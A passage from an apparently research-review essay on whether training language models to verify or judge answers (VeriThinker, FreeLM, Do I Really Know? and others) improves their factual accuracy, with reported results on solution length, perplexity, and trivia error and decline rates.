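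The best model also improved by about 8 points each on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and other subjects. Both are multiple-choice tests that mix knowledge with reasoning, so the gains don't show whether the model could write more facts.

### Verdicts without a written check

The two methods above train models to write a page of text about each answer. Exam-style training on a letter or on "True" provides much less training signal. *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to exam-style training. Its models read a problem with a worked solution and learned to reply with one fixed sentence if the solution was correct and another if it was faulty. The loss covered only the reply.

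This training changed how the models wrote. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average solution on MATH500 fell from 3,790 tokens to 2,125, while its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, a difference of four problems. Replacing the sentences with the words "North" and "South" or swapping the two verdicts had a similar effect. Assigning the verdicts at random did not shorten the solutions, so the model must have learned something from the difference between right and wrong solutions.

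The researchers then looked at the word "Wait", which the model typically writes when it starts to recheck its work. After training, "Wait" became much less likely when the solution so far was correct, and about 1% more likely when the researchers had inserted a mistake, such as 3 × 7 = 27. Training on bare verdicts can therefore improve a decision that the model makes while writing, such as whether to recheck, but a one-word factual answer involves no such decision. Even in mathematics, the model already solved nearly all the problems, and it mostly learned to stop rechecking correct work.

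An older experiment shows what can go wrong when training consists only of verdicts. In *FreeLM*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023) converted 30 datasets, for tasks such as question answering and topic classification, into statements for a model to judge true or false. They trained a version of GPT-2 with about 0.3 billion parameters, alternating between judging these statements and predicting web text.

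They measured the damage to writing by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the original GPT-2 scored 30.2 and the alternating version scored 33.7. When training left out ordinary text prediction, perplexity rose to between 8,000 and 9,000, and nearly all the scores for judging fell.

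A model in that state can't write usable sentences, let alone true ones. The damage was likely because the verdict came from a separate output layer and nothing in the loss preserved the model's ability to predict words. The later mathematics experiments avoided this damage by having models give their verdicts in words. *FreeLM* is a good reason to test a model's writing after training it on judgements, but weak evidence that current methods would ruin that writing.

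### Why a forgotten name is different

The gains in mathematics depend partly on a model's ability to work out whether a solution is right, so in the terms of *The Future of Facts*, the gap there is computational rather than factual. A model can check the answer 21 by redoing the calculation, but if it has never learned that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, more careful checking won't supply the venue's name.

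Two sets of measurements support this distinction. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine tasks and calculated how much a solver's accuracy would rise if it generated answers until a checker accepted one. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on knowledge of the world or of a science, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one. Models gained least when they checked their own answers.

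In *Mind the Gap* (2024), models wrote 128 answers to each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. Each model then rated its own answers, and the researchers kept those rated most likely to be correct. This raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 by only 0.28 percentage points, from 41.45%. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering the same model's solutions raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. However, Natural Questions covers familiar facts. Models can recognise some less familiar facts that they don't recall, so training them to check answers might still help with those.

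Checking could help with such facts in two ways. It might strengthen the stored link between the club and the band, or it might teach the model to test its first answer against related facts. If that answer is Blur, recalling that the club was in Manchester and that Blur came from London could lead the model to reject it and perhaps produce Oasis. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts that models can't recall directly, so the second way is plausible for facts with useful clues around them. It would do little for a lottery number, which has no such clues.

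The form of the check also matters here. A written check that mentions Manchester and Oasis trains the model to produce words that an open answer needs, while answering only "False" to a statement about Blur just rules out one band.

### Training against factual errors

In the closest experiment on facts, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (*Do I Really Know?*, 2026) taught models to check their own answers to trivia questions in a fixed sequence. The model answers the question, asks itself a related question, answers that, and then answers the original question again. It then judges whether its two answers to the original question agree, and finally either gives an answer or declines.

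The researchers built training examples from each model's own responses to TriviaQA questions, but a larger model generated the related questions and judged the agreement. They kept only examples in which a correct first answer had passed the check or a wrong one had failed it. They also left wrong answers out of the loss, so the model saw them as context but was not trained to produce them.

The table gives the percentage of new TriviaQA questions that each of five of the eight models answered correctly, and the percentage it answered wrongly. The models declined the rest. In refusal training, the comparison method, a model learns to decline questions it previously got wrong.

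| Model | Before: correct | Before: wrong | Checking: correct | Checking: wrong | Refusal training: correct | Refusal training: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 | 40.8 | 54.4 | 17.5 | 46.6 | 13.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 | 22.0 | 74.3 | 9.7 | 64.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 32.2 | 60.9 | 9.8 | 52.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 14.8 | 75.0 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 | 23.1 | 72.0 | 8.8 | 62.4 | 6.4 |

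After learning to check, all eight models made far fewer false statements and gave slightly fewer correct answers. They kept many more correct answers than they did after refusal training. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer, but a few answers also changed from wrong to right. Gemma-2-9B declined 16.0% of the questions. The declined questions that it used to answer correctly made up 4.8% of the full set, but its share of correct answers fell by only 2.7 points, so it must have newly answered at least 2.1% of the full set correctly. This may be due to the second attempt at each question, practice on trivia, or random variation.

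On unfamiliar questions, Gemma-2-9B more often declined questions that it had previously got right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 44.2% to 56.0%, but it declined about one question that it had previously got right for every four it answered correctly.

What each model learned also seems specific to its own weaknesses. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on examples built from Gemma-2-9B's answers, it almost never declined to answer, and its error rate barely improved.

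This is good evidence that checking can reduce false statements, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning to judge. The models also trained on correct answers, and at test time they wrote out the whole check before replying. The results don't show what they would have written without the check.

In related work, *FINER* (2026) trained image-reading models to handle questions containing small false details, and the models also hallucinated less on tests with written answers. On one of these tests, the hallucination rate fell for every model, to 10% for one. But the models could look at the image, so they didn't have to recall the facts.

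*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) trained a model to judge its own answers true or false, as part of a larger method for reducing hallucinations. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used a model's judgements to choose its training text. Models trained on their own writing, filtered this way, often wrote more factual long answers than models trained on verified text. This method uses the judgements only to select text for the model to imitate, so the model gets no practice at judging.

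No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model only to detect factual errors, using accurate labels, and then measured its unaided answers to open questions about other facts. The *RankAlign* experiments on TriviaQA were the closest in one respect, because their loss acted only on the word "Yes". But they trained the models to agree with their own writing, so they provide little evidence about the effect of accurate labels.
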